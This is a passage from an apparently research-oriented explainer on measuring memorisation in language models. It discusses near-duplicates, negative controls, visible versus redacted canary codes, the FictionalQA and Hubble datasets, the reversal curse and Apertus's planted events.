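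They also report similar results for sequences of 100 tokens, but four percentages in that table exactly match those from the 50-token experiment. This looks like a copying error, so the 100-token figures should not count as a second confirmation.

*Train Once, Answer All* provides better confirmation. Its test, in which a retrained model still completed 74.4% of natural passages, replicated this experiment. The difference between 74.4% and 40% has no clear meaning, because the two experiments used different models, training data and passages.

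### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates, passages that overlap heavily with another without being identical to it, can cause surviving completions. In the filtering experiment, researchers searched the training data for passages that differed from a surviving sequence by fewer than 20 token edits, and they found some for every sequence they checked. One sequence was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Other pages quoted it with an ellipsis or slightly different punctuation, so the exact filter missed them. Another was an advertisement that an essay-selling site had used on many pages, changing only the essay's title. The search took so much computation that the researchers checked only six sequences, two for each of three filters, so it doesn't show how many surviving completions near-duplicates cause.

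Near-duplicates also create a problem for counterfactual memorisation, because its value depends on what the researcher removes. Suppose that a licence appears in the training data as 20 exact copies and 200 near-duplicates, and that the model reproduces it in 95% of attempts. Invented results for three ways of removing it might be:

| Removed before retraining | Recovery without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
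|---|---|---|
| one exact copy | 0.95 | 0 |
| all exact copies | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| all exact copies and near-duplicates | 0.05 | 0.90 |

All three values are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures the effect of one document, while the last shows whether the model learned the wording from this family of texts at all. So even when a counterfactual score is near zero, the model may have memorised the text from the remaining copies rather than worked it out from general knowledge.

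The filtering experiment shows that a model retrained without unwanted text may still produce that text. This matters for attempts to delete data from a model, because developers often treat such retraining as the ideal method.

The mosaic memory experiments of Shilov and colleagues did not settle whether a model can memorise a text from altered copies alone. The researchers who ran the filtering experiment tested this. They took texts of about 250 tokens, recent enough that the models were very unlikely to have trained on them, such as part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 distorted versions of each text and used only those to fine-tune Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights.

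When the researchers replaced about half the tokens with random ones, in different places each time, even the smallest model learned to reproduce the original exactly. Models also generally learned the original when letters were randomly switched between upper and lower case, which changes the tokens but not the spelling. They mostly failed when the text was chopped into 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens, and larger pieces worked only for some models. These results show that a model can assemble a text that never appeared whole in its training data. In these experiments, that took hundreds of overlapping versions made deliberately from the original, so they do not show how often it happens with ordinary web text.

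Random codes largely avoid this difficulty, since no other document is likely to link Adler's name to 2893. Any near-duplicates are then ones the researcher planted. If an experiment uses several altered copies of one email, the researcher should include or exclude them all with a single coin toss. Otherwise the model may learn the code of a supposedly zero-dose email from another copy that stayed in the training data.

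### Negative controls

A negative control applies the whole measurement procedure to text that the model could not have memorised, so any text it classifies as memorised is a false positive. A dispute about copyrighted books shows what such a control has to rule out.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For each excerpt of a few hundred words, they generated 100 passages and marked every run of five or more words that also occurred anywhere in the book. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. The longest unbroken match exceeded 460 words.

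Cooper, who studies how to extract training data from models, rejected the coverage figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026). Cooper accepted the long matches as real memorisation but argued that the figure could include two kinds of false positive.

A five-word match can be a coincidence, because runs such as "two cups on the table" turn up in ordinary English. The usual minimum in this field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Repeated attempts make coincidences much more likely. If a single generated passage had a 2% chance of containing a particular five-word run by coincidence, the chance of finding it in at least one of 100 passages would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. For 24 of the 243 combinations of a book and a model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single passage matched its own excerpt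 for more than 20 words.

The other is leakage from the prompt. A summary contains names, events and often phrases from the original. Liu and colleagues discounted any run of five words that also occurred in the prompt, but a model can put scattered words back together. In Cooper's invented example, the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to "go down to the marsh". The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book but contains no five-word run from the summary. Cooper reports that the much weaker Llama 2 7B behaved similarly in control experiments for *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a paper by Cooper and others on when near-exact output is valid evidence of extraction.

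As a control, Cooper proposes running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, with summaries of those books in the prompts. Coincidence and leakage would inflate the coverage of these books too, and the researchers could measure by how much.

Liu and colleagues compared their main results with a model fine-tuned on synthetic stories. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 6.3% before any fine-tuning and 19.4% after fine-tuning on the synthetic stories. They treat the synthetic-story result as minimal extraction. Cooper objects that 19.4% cannot be negligible in a control and also count as a fifth of a book in the main results. The models had probably trained on the novel, so the comparison is not a clean negative control. After the same synthetic fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced an unbroken match of 90 words, which is hard to explain without memorisation.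 The 19.4% is therefore a mixture of memorised text and false positives in unknown proportions.

Cooper also wrote that the paper gave no breakdown of match lengths and no suitable test for false positives. A version of the paper does contain a breakdown, along with two further controls. When the models were fine-tuned on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested on other authors, coverage averaged 48.5%. Of the covered words, 76.6% were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more. This suggests that on average less than 3% of a book was in runs long enough to meet the usual standard. Results varied widely between books, however. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, which neither coincidence nor a reassembled summary plausibly explains.

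The two added controls compare the test books with unrelated books and with passages generated for unrelated books. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting chance level is well below their main results, which answers part of the objection about common phrases. The controls do not address leakage, because a summary of one book reveals nothing about the wording of another. Testing on new books, each with its own summary, would address both problems.

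Even new books are an imperfect control, because they may differ from older ones in style and subject, which alone could make them harder for a model to predict. Zero-dose tracers avoid this problem because a coin toss decides which tracers are planted and which are left out. They work as a negative control only if the researcher tests them and the planted ones in the same way, with the same prompts, number of attempts and rule for counting a success.

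Even a random code can be recovered by chance if the model gets enough attempts. Suppose a researcher samples 100 completions for each of 64 employees and counts a code as recovered if it appears at least once. A model that picked four-digit numbers uniformly at random would make 6,400 guesses, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being correct. Its probability of recovering at least one code would be 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴⁰⁰, or about 47%. Recovering one of the 64 codes would therefore be little evidence of memorisation, but recovering ten would be very strong evidence.

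## Separate recall from copying the prompt

If a test draft still contains Noel Adler's code, a reply ending in 2893 is almost no evidence that the model memorised the code, because it may have copied it from the draft. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing each canary with prompts that differ only in the code. The researcher can keep the code as it was in training, replace it with a word such as "redacted", or use a different code.

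| Source of the answer | Code kept | Code hidden | Code replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a link between Adler's email and 2893 | 2893 | 2893 | 2893 |
| Copying digits from the prompt | 2893 | chance | the new code |
| Decoding an encoded code in the prompt | 2893 | chance | the new code, even one absent from training |

Keeping the code in the prompt checks that the model can still do the task, but it doesn't separate any of these accounts. Hiding the code separates recall from copying and decoding. Replacing it is not fully decisive, because a model that writes the new code may also have stored the old one. The researcher can check for this by measuring the old code's exposure while the new code is in the prompt. That exposure was near chance for Qwen3-1.7B in the email task, trained with visible codes at dose 16.

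### Training with the code visible or redacted

Schwarzschild and colleagues used these prompts on their email, Banking77, financial-table and screenshot tasks. The target reply always contained the code, and the input either showed it or hid it. For the canaries in the screenshot task, the model had to type a reference code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP into a search field.

The table gives median exposure with the code hidden at test time. The last column shows how often a model trained on visible codes copied a replacement.

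| Model and task | Trained with code visible | Trained with code redacted | Replacement copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Banking77 | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 (maximum) by 16 appearances | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, financial tables | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 (maximum) by 32 appearances | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 (maximum) by 4 appearances | 91.2% |

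Without canaries in the training data, the median was about 1 on both Banking77 and the screenshots, so the figures for visible codes are close to chance. The Banking77 figure comes from one set of 64 canaries, but the financial-table result held in each of three runs (0.76, 1.07 and 0.81). After 128 appearances, the four screenshot models copied between 64.8% and 92.6% of replacements and never wrote the original code, so their failures on this test were not cases of recall.

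### Training with the code encoded

An encoded code gives the model all the information it needs but can't simply be copied. In some email runs, Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote 2893 as the binary number 00101101001101. In others they used a chain of fruit names, in which the digits 0 to 9 stand for apple, banana, cherry, date, elderberry, fig, grape, kiwi, lemon and mango. The first digit becomes its own fruit. Each later digit is added to the digit before it, and the last digit of the sum picks the fruit:

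- 2 gives cherry.
- 8 + 2 = 10, which gives 0, apple.
- 9 + 8 = 17, which gives 7, kiwi.
- 3 + 9 = 12, which gives 2, cherry.

The draft therefore contains "cherry apple kiwi cherry". To decode it, the model must work from left to right, subtracting each digit it has found from the next number and adding 10 if the result is negative. The prompt did not explain this rule.

When the code was hidden at test time and the dose was 16 or above, median exposure for models trained on binary or fruit codes fell between the medians for visible and redacted training. But at dose 64, models trained on redacted codes recovered all 64 codes exactly, while those trained on visible, binary or fruit codes recovered none.

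Models trained on encoded codes could still recover them when the encoded form was in the prompt. That looks like decoding, but further tests at dose 64 point to something else:

| Code in the prompt | Binary, Qwen3-1.7B | Binary, Qwen3-4B | Fruit, Qwen3-1.7B | Fruit, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The canary's own, encoded | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Another canary's, encoded | 58 of 64 | 53 of 64 | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
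| A new code, encoded | 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 | 4 of 256 | 5 of 256 |
| The same new code in plain digits | 224 of 256 | 253 of 256 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |

The models had mostly memorised which encoded string goes with which code. This memory depends on the encoded string, not on the sender. A researcher who replaced Adler's fruits only with those of another training email would have wrongly concluded that the model could decode. The replacement therefore has to be a code that never appeared in training, and the researcher also needs the plain-digit control to check that the model can write new codes at all.

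The models partly generalised to new codes. Every model got the first digit right for at least 220 of the 256 new codes, but the last digit right for only 26 to 45, where guessing would get about 26. In the fruit code, the first fruit translates directly into the first digit, while later digits require the subtraction.

In the screenshot task, Schwarzschild and colleagues displayed each random character as eight binary digits. After 128 appearances, all four models recovered nearly every code from its own binary form, but none when the panel containing it was removed. When the panel showed the binary form of a different code, the models never produced that code and often wrote the original one. They must have learned some link between the rest of the screenshot and the original code, even though they could not recover the exact code with the panel removed. Exposure did reveal this link in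 some models. Median exposure with the code hidden was 14.29 in InternVL3-8B but only 2.71 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

### Why a visible code leaves so little trace

The likely explanation is that a model which can copy the code already predicts it well, so training does little to connect it with Adler's name. This effect could be large. If the model gives the correct digit probability *p*, the derivative of the loss (using natural logarithms) with respect to the model's raw score for that digit is *p* − 1. A model guessing among ten digits has *p* = 0.1, so the derivative has a size of 0.9. If copying raises *p* to 0.999, the size drops to 0.001. At that rate, the derivatives from 512 visible appearances add up to about 0.5, which is less than the 0.9 from the first redacted appearance alone.

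The value 0.999 is an assumption, and the link from small gradients to low exposure is an inference. But Schwarzschild and colleagues tested copying before fine-tuning. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B reproduced all 256 new codes when the prompt contained them in plain digits, and none when it contained them in binary or as fruits.

Another of their experiments supports the explanation more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on screenshots that showed each code as eight fruit names. The instruction gave the full decoding rules, and each canary appeared four times. When each fruit stood for one character, the model learned to decode some new codes, and median exposure with the code hidden was 1.73. When the fruits were chained, the model decoded few or no new codes, and the median was 6.87. Both versions contained the complete code, but they differed in whether the model learned to use it.

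A grid of simpler transformations fits the same pattern. Reversing the characters left median exposure between 1.2 and 1.9. Moving every letter and digit four places along gave 3.05, and combining that shift with reversing all eight characters gave 8.76. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that the grid doesn't isolate how hard a code is to decode.

Another possible explanation is that the model trained on visible codes stored the code but can't retrieve it when the prompt hides it. Such a prompt is unfamiliar to that model, but it matches the training inputs of a model trained on redacted codes. The email comparison partly guards against this, because every run also included 16 other senders whose codes were redacted, with four appearances each, so all the models had some practice supplying a code that was missing from the draft. Starting from an untrained network would be a stronger check.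 Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a network which hasn't yet learned to copy might memorise even visible codes.

### Support and conflict from other studies

If models copy because copying works, they should copy less when the prompt is unreliable. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found this with a replacement test. They trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions with the help of a retrieved passage, which did not always contain the answer. At test time they changed the answer in the passage, for instance making Taiwan the country that the United States fought in the First World War. Their memorisation ratio is

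*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ the share in which it gives the substitute. On questions from the training set, the ratio was 29.5%. It was higher for models whose training passages contained the answer less often. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to the training data, it fell to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports the same relationship in models that read many passages at once.

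The ratio excludes replies that match neither answer. T5 could also have learned about Germany in pretraining, so the ratio does not isolate what the model stored during fine-tuning.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) offers a theory in which a model combines two predictors, one using the prompt and one using the weights, and a gate learns which to follow for each kind of input. More training data can make the weight-based predictor accurate enough to take over. Repetition could therefore turn copying into recall, but when the code is visible in the prompt, copying leaves almost no error for recall to remove. That would fit the near-chance exposure after 512 appearances.

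The clearest conflicting evidence comes from models that answer questions about scanned documents. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) took training questions whose answers were written in the scan, much like visible codes, then blanked out the answers and asked the same questions. To exclude answers that a model could work out from the rest of the page, they trained a comparison model without the 4,654 test items and counted only answers that it failed to give.

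By this measure, a model called Donut had memorised 63 answers, or 1.4%, when trained at the highest image resolution. Some of the answers that models recalled had appeared only once in training. Models can therefore memorise an answer even when it is visible. As the training resolution fell, the number of answers Donut had memorised rose to 109, 168 and then 756. Pinto and colleagues suggest that models memorise an answer more easily when it is harder to read, which agrees with the explanation for the canaries.

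The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If models recalled 1.35% of visible codes, a test of 64 canaries would still find none about 42% of the time, since (1 − 0.0135)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.42. A median near chance would not reveal such rare cases either. The screenshot experiments are stronger evidence that visible codes are safer. At every dose, each of four models made no exact recoveries in 216 attempts, although those attempts reused the same 72 canaries.

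### What a low reading leaves open

Schwarzschild and colleagues got all their results from supervised fine-tuning in which the loss covered only the reply. In pretraining, the loss normally covers every token, so a model has to predict a code at its first appearance in a document, where there is nothing earlier to copy. This resembles training on redacted codes. Low exposure after fine-tuning on visible codes is therefore no evidence about pretraining on the same emails.

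The results also don't cover secrets that appear in the input but never in the reply. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this case with patients' records from a German hospital. They gave each model the text just before a name, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name. After fine-tuning, correct completions rose from 15 to 47 in Qwen3-1.7B but fell from 83 to 48 in Llama 3.1 8B. Repeated runs of a smaller Llama model gave a mean of 46 with a standard deviation of 26, so differences of this size are weak evidence in either direction. It also matters whether the loss covers the input, because if it does, training teaches the model to predict the names directly, and otherwise any memorisation is a side effect of learning the replies.

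A model can also learn not to give an answer that is missing from its input. Pinto and colleagues added copies of the training documents with the answer blanked out and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the correct reply. This cut the number of answers they could extract with the prompts they tried to 2 in Donut and 0 in the other models, but it does not show that the weights no longer held the answers. Exposure is useful in such cases because it can rank a code even when the model does not output it.

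The email company should match its tracers' training inputs to its real data. If staff usually include their codes in their drafts, most tracers should have visible codes. But some drafts will omit or mistype the code, and the model will have to supply digits it cannot copy. The company should plant a separate group of tracers for those cases, because a low score on tracers with visible codes would not show how the model behaves in them.

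## Separate stored wording from stored facts

A model that completes Adler's email with 2893 may have stored only the wording of that email, or it may have stored the fact that 2893 is his code. To tell which, a researcher has to ask questions in new wording, but there is little to ask about a four-digit code. An invented event has people, places, dates and causes, so they can describe it in many wordings and ask many questions about it.

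### Why the facts have to be invented

A correct answer is no evidence that a model learned from a planted document if the model could already give that answer without it. *MemGym* (2026) tests how well AI agents retain information during long tasks. In a pilot that used real people and figures, the model scored 0.70 to 0.85 out of 1 without the earlier documents it was supposed to need. After the developers replaced the real names and numbers with invented ones, the average score without the documents fell to 0.113, compared with 0.808 with them. They fixed other parts of the test at the same time, so the invented details may not account for the whole drop.

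An invented fact can still be easy to predict. For the biographies in Hubble, Wei and colleagues chose names that suited each person's nationality, so even models trained without the biographies could sometimes predict the nationality from the name. Each biography also contains a long random ID, which no model could predict without having seen it.

### How FictionalQA makes its events

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-4o at every stage of building the FictionalQA dataset:

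1. The model writes 100 short premises, each based on a year and a few random words. The prompt asks for events that could have happened on Earth but didn't, and rules out science-fiction subjects such as time travel.
2. It expands each premise into a structured outline that lists people and organisations, events, places, times and reasons.
3. It turns each outline into 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. This gives 1,500 documents.
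4. It writes five questions about each document, or 7,500 in all.
5. It attempts the questions "blind", without the documents. The researchers drop those it gets right, along with exact duplicates, which leaves 3,036.

One of these questions is "Who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon?", and the answer is Thomas Bright. To make a multiple-choice version, the researchers pooled the answers to all the questions. For each question, a small Llama model then picked three wrong answers with a similar grammatical form to the right one.

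### What to hold out

The researchers trained models on some of the documents and held out the rest. The meaning of an improvement on the held-out documents depends on what they share with the training data.

| Split | In training | Held out | What could cause an improvement on the held-out material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 10 of the 15 documents about every event | one document in each style about every event | facts about the event, the style, general features of the dataset |
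| Style | documents in four styles about every event | documents in the fifth style | facts about the event, general features of the dataset |
| Event | all documents about two thirds of the events | all documents about the other events | the style, general features of the dataset |
| Outline | outlines of two thirds of the events | outlines of the other events | the layout, general features of the dataset |

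The document and event splits both have about 1,000 training documents. If models improve more on held-out documents in the document split, knowledge of the particular events is a likely reason.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with up to 8 billion weights. On average, 5% of the examples in each batch came from FictionalQA and the rest were ordinary web text. When they tried 50% and 100%, the models memorised the wording without any visible period of generalisation.

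At 5%, the loss on held-out documents fell, then rose as the models overfitted the training documents. Every model's minimum loss was lower in the document split than in the event split, as one would expect if the models had learned something about the particular events, but the difference was small.

The researchers then tested the models on the multiple-choice questions, which were not in the training data. Training on documents raised accuracy, and larger models scored higher. The document and style splits helped most, the event split helped less and the outlines helped least, although a human reader might expect to find facts most easily in an outline. Yet the models' loss on the training outlines was close to zero, so the models had memorised most of those outlines.

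This result suggests that a model can memorise a text without being able to use its facts, and that varied wording helps. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. After step 50, about 6.4 of the 128 examples in each batch came from FictionalQA, or about 2,880 in total by step 500. If each document filled one example, the models had by then gone through 1,000 documents about three times, but through 66 outlines about 44 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of having few outlines from the effect of the outlines' lack of variety.

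The outlines also covered only two thirds of the events, while the document split covered them all. GPT-4o wrote the questions from a particular document, which may have contained details that the outline lacked. A fairer test would compare ten copies of one document about each event with single copies of ten documents that state the same facts.

### Better answers about events that were not in training

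The event split should separate knowledge of particular events from everything else, because a model cannot learn facts about an event that was not in its training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy rose almost as much on questions about the held-out events:

| Questions about | Number of questions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
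| events in training | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| held-out events | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

The FictionalQA documents must have caused these gains, since training on web text alone produced none. But if the general benefits of training were the same for both groups, knowledge of particular events added only about 0.5 points.

On events in training, the model changed 357 answers from wrong to right and 91 from right to wrong. On held-out events, it changed 183 from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong. Based on these published counts, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 1.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 4. The true interval is probably wider, because this calculation treats questions about the same event as independent. The experiment does not show that the model learned any particular facts, but it doesn't rule out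 a gain of a few points.

The answer options explain part of the improvement on held-out events. For the question about the Waterfall Whisper, the wrong options were "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". Only the correct option is a person's name, so a model that has become better at matching answers to questions can choose it without knowing the event. The blind-answer filter could not detect this problem, because GPT-4o attempted the questions without the options.

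"Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model often preferred it before training. Switching away from it accounts for 26% of the newly correct answers on events in training and 30% on held-out events. With those cases excluded, the model still corrected similar shares of its wrong answers, 21.0% on events in training and 19.1% on held-out events.

When the answer appeared word for word in the source document, the model corrected 34.6% of its wrong answers about events in training and 32.0% of those about held-out events. For other questions, it corrected about 12% in both groups. This pattern also points to something other than knowledge of events, because the model never trained on the documents about the held-out events and their wording can't have helped it. Questions with word-for-word answers were probably easier for another reason, perhaps because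 many of the answers were distinctive names.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also checked whether names and words shared between events explained the improvement, and found no sign that they did. They conclude that the models were learning mainly from general patterns in the data. This is a reasonable reading, but the poor answer options may also hide factual learning. For example, one question offered both "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", and only the first counted as correct. The researchers later released new questions with purpose-written options but have not reported training results with them.

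A better design would give every event two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether Thomas Bright or Martin Hale discovered the phenomenon. A coin toss decides which version enters training, and the model is then tested on its choice between the two names, using a question worded differently from the training text. General skill at answering questions can't help, because both answers fit equally well. With 200 events, a model that had learned none of the facts would choose the trained version about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A score of 130 would be strong evidence that the model had memorised facts.

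### Paraphrases in Hubble

Hubble includes the reverse of that design, keeping the meaning the same and varying the wording. Wei and colleagues took pairs of paraphrases, such as two versions of a news headline, and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The models began to prefer the inserted version after as few as four copies. Since both versions mean the same thing, this preference is evidence that the models memorised the wording.

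Hubble uses biographies to test memory for facts. One begins "Dora Sloan is from the United States" and goes on to give her birthplace, university, date of birth and other details. A test of whether the model knows her university can give it the whole biography up to that point or only her name. For the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 exact copies in the training data were enough for nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt included most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower with only the name.

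To test the effect of varied wording, the researchers trained further models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which each copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program checked that every detail was still there. In the larger model, this had opposite effects on two multiple-choice tests:

| Prompt | Exact copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
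| Whole biography except one detail | 100% correct | 89% correct |
| Name only, at high doses | lower accuracy | higher accuracy |

Exact copies worked better when the prompt closely matched the training text, while paraphrases worked better when the prompt contained only the person's name. This is consistent with exact copies strengthening memory of the wording and paraphrases strengthening the link between a person and a fact. But the benefit of paraphrases depended on the model and the test. After training on paraphrases, the 1-billion-weight model could not generate the details itself.

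The random IDs show the same contrast within the models trained on exact copies. These models could generate an ID when prompted with the full biography that preceded it, but not when prompted with the name alone, which they usually followed with a generic statement. They had stored the ID as part of a text, and this test detected no link between the ID and the name, though measuring exposure might reveal a weaker one.

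### Earlier work on invented facts and varied wording

Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar effect of wording in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023). They trained small models on invented biographies, taught them to answer questions about some of the people, and tested them on the others. Models trained on a single version of each biography could memorise it and still fail almost completely on the questions. They did much better when training included several wordings of each biography, with the sentences in different orders. With varied wording, a simple probe could also read a person's details from the model's internal activations at the person's name. With a single wording, those details depended more on the rest of the text. Hubble's results agree with this explanation, although Wei and colleagues did not run such a probe.

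In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted passages of invented knowledge during pretraining, many about futuristic subjects such as interstellar travel, and tracked the probability of the missing words in statements about them. Each appearance of a passage raised the probability, and later training reversed part of the gain. Models forgot faster when the passages were exact duplicates than when they were paraphrases. Varied wording may therefore help a model retain a fact as well as use it.

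### Test questions that did not transfer

Paraphrases did not help with MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Wei and colleagues also inserted into Hubble. After training on paraphrased MMLU questions with their answers, the same two models did no better than guessing on the original questions.

WinoGrande, a test of common sense, uses pairs of questions such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". The answer changes from "trophy" to "suitcase". Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair into the training data. The models did worse on the other sentence than on questions unrelated to any they had trained on. Memorising one sentence would have this effect if it made the models more likely to give the same answer to the other, where that answer is wrong.

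Training on WinoGrande answers in one format also did not help the models answer in another. Some items appeared in the training data as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When the test used the other format, accuracy was lower than on unseen items. For items trained as multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the other format fell as the dose rose. The correct answer was the same in both formats, so the explanation for the paired sentences does not apply here.

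A test called ELLie produced the opposite error, a gain on held-out questions that looked like generalisation. Models trained without any ELLie questions scored close to zero, while models trained on some of them correctly answered more than half of the zero-dose questions, which were left out of training. The researchers then noticed that many questions shared an opening sentence with others but had been randomly assigned different doses, so a zero-dose question could closely resemble questions in the training data. They concluded that ELLie was unsuitable for measuring the effect of dose. Researchers should draw one dose for each group of related questions, just as they should use a single coin toss for all the altered copies of an email.

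### What distinguishes the cases

Biographies transferred and MMLU questions did not, although both had a different paraphrase for every copy, so varied wording alone can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that every paraphrase of a biography kept the person's name. The model could link "Dora Sloan" to her university in many contexts, and the test prompt contained the same name. An MMLU question often has no fixed phrase like this, so a paraphrase can change most of the words that identify it. If this explanation is right, even the success with biographies might rest on an association between particular words. Testing this would require a prompt that identifies Dora without her name, for example by her birthplace and occupation.

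The models' weak general ability may also have contributed to the failure. Wei and colleagues trained the paraphrase models on 100 billion tokens. The standard 8-billion-weight model with the same amount of training scored only 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that weak may know an answer and still fail to select the right letter. The standard model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 53.9%. Repeating the paraphrase experiment at that scale would show whether weak general ability caused the failure.

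WinoGrande differs from both because the models trained on only one wording of each item, up to 256 times. Its paired sentences also share almost all their words but have different answers, so remembering the wording causes errors that it could not cause in the biographies. None of these experiments varied just one of these features, so the explanations are untested.

### Asking for the fact in reverse

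A model that can recall a fact in new wording can still fail when the parts of the fact are reversed. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could not answer when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name, so the failure was not limited to generating the answer.

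This is probably because the name always came before the title in training. Gradient steps then raise the probability of the title after the name, but nothing directly trains the model to produce the name after the title. So even if a model stores facts separately from their wording, it may have stored a fact in only one direction.

Later papers have clarified the cause without overturning the finding. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) showed that training on the text in both directions greatly reduces the problem. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) found that models handle reversals much better when the statement is in the prompt. The failure therefore depends on how the model learned the statement, and models can often make the inference. A tracer experiment should test both directions,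 because a stored fact could look absent when the question runs in the untrained direction.

A researcher can also use the trained direction to work backwards. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

If every candidate for A is equally likely beforehand, the best guess given B is the candidate that makes B most probable. A test in Hubble works this way. Wei and colleagues added chats between invented usernames to the training data, with each user speaking as a particular character, such as a dancer who dislikes country music, but left out the descriptions of these characters. The models were right about as often as chance when choosing which of ten descriptions matched a username. When choosing which of ten usernames matched a description, the largest model trained on 100 billion tokens was right up to 34% of the time for chats that appeared 64 times.

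Both tests measured the probability of a description after a username, so the result does not show that the model does better in the untrained direction. The test with ten descriptions is harder to pass because some descriptions are more probable than others after any username. Comparing ten usernames before the same description removes that difference. The 34% is therefore evidence that the model linked usernames to characters, but not that it could recall a username when given a description.

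### The invented events in Apertus

Kirchenbauer and colleagues left open whether invented events would have any measurable effect in full pretraining, where they would make up far less than 5% of the data. Apertus, a family of open Swiss language models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, could be used to test this. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data include a modified version of FictionalQA with 100 events and 15 documents about each. The researchers divided the documents into four groups, or folds. They left one fold out of training and repeated the others 10, 100 and 1,000 times.

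If the folds are equal in size, this makes 375 × 1,110 = 416,250 copies. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.003% of the 15 trillion training tokens.

Apertus's training is designed to prevent verbatim memorisation. It uses a version of the Goldfish loss that ignores about 2% of the tokens. A fixed rule chooses which tokens to ignore based on the surrounding 50 tokens, so it ignores the same ones in every exact copy of a passage. The chance that a run of 50 tokens has none ignored is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and for 500 tokens it is about 0.004%. The model therefore gets no direct training on some of the steps it would need to recite a long passage. But another document about the same event puts an ignored fact in a different context, where the rule will usually leave it in the loss. In principle, this allows a model to learn the facts of an event while making it hard to learn the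 documents word for word.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they split the documents into folds, but not whether all the documents about an event went into the same fold. If each event's documents were kept together, the held-out fold contains only new events. It would then reveal general improvements of the kind that affected FictionalQA, and the other folds would show how dose affects factual memorisation. If each event's documents were spread over the folds, the held-out fold tests known events in new wording. That would leave no untrained events for comparison, and the facts of most events would have appeared at several doses.

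The planted documents are public, so other researchers can check how the folds were made. Nobody appears to have published results from them yet. Anyone who tests them with multiple-choice questions will need better answer options than those in the original FictionalQA set, or the models may again answer questions correctly about events that were not in training.

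## Tag facts by source and test whether the tag is stored with them

Facts in training data usually come with some sign of their origin, such as a web address, a date or a warning. A researcher can attach similar labels to planted facts and test whether the model keeps them. Suppose some training documents give the codes of invented employees, and half of the documents, chosen by coin toss, are headed "staff directory" while the rest are headed "anonymous forum". After training, the researcher can ask for the codes without mentioning a source and measure whether the answers depend on the label. They can also test whether they can recover the label by asking the model or examining its internal activations.

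| | Label recoverable | Label not recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Directory codes answered better | the model stored the label and may use it when answering | the label changed how well the model learned the fact, but the model did not keep it |
| Both kinds answered equally well | the model stored the label, but it makes no difference to the answers | the model absorbed the fact and lost the label |

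### Random tags that predict reliability

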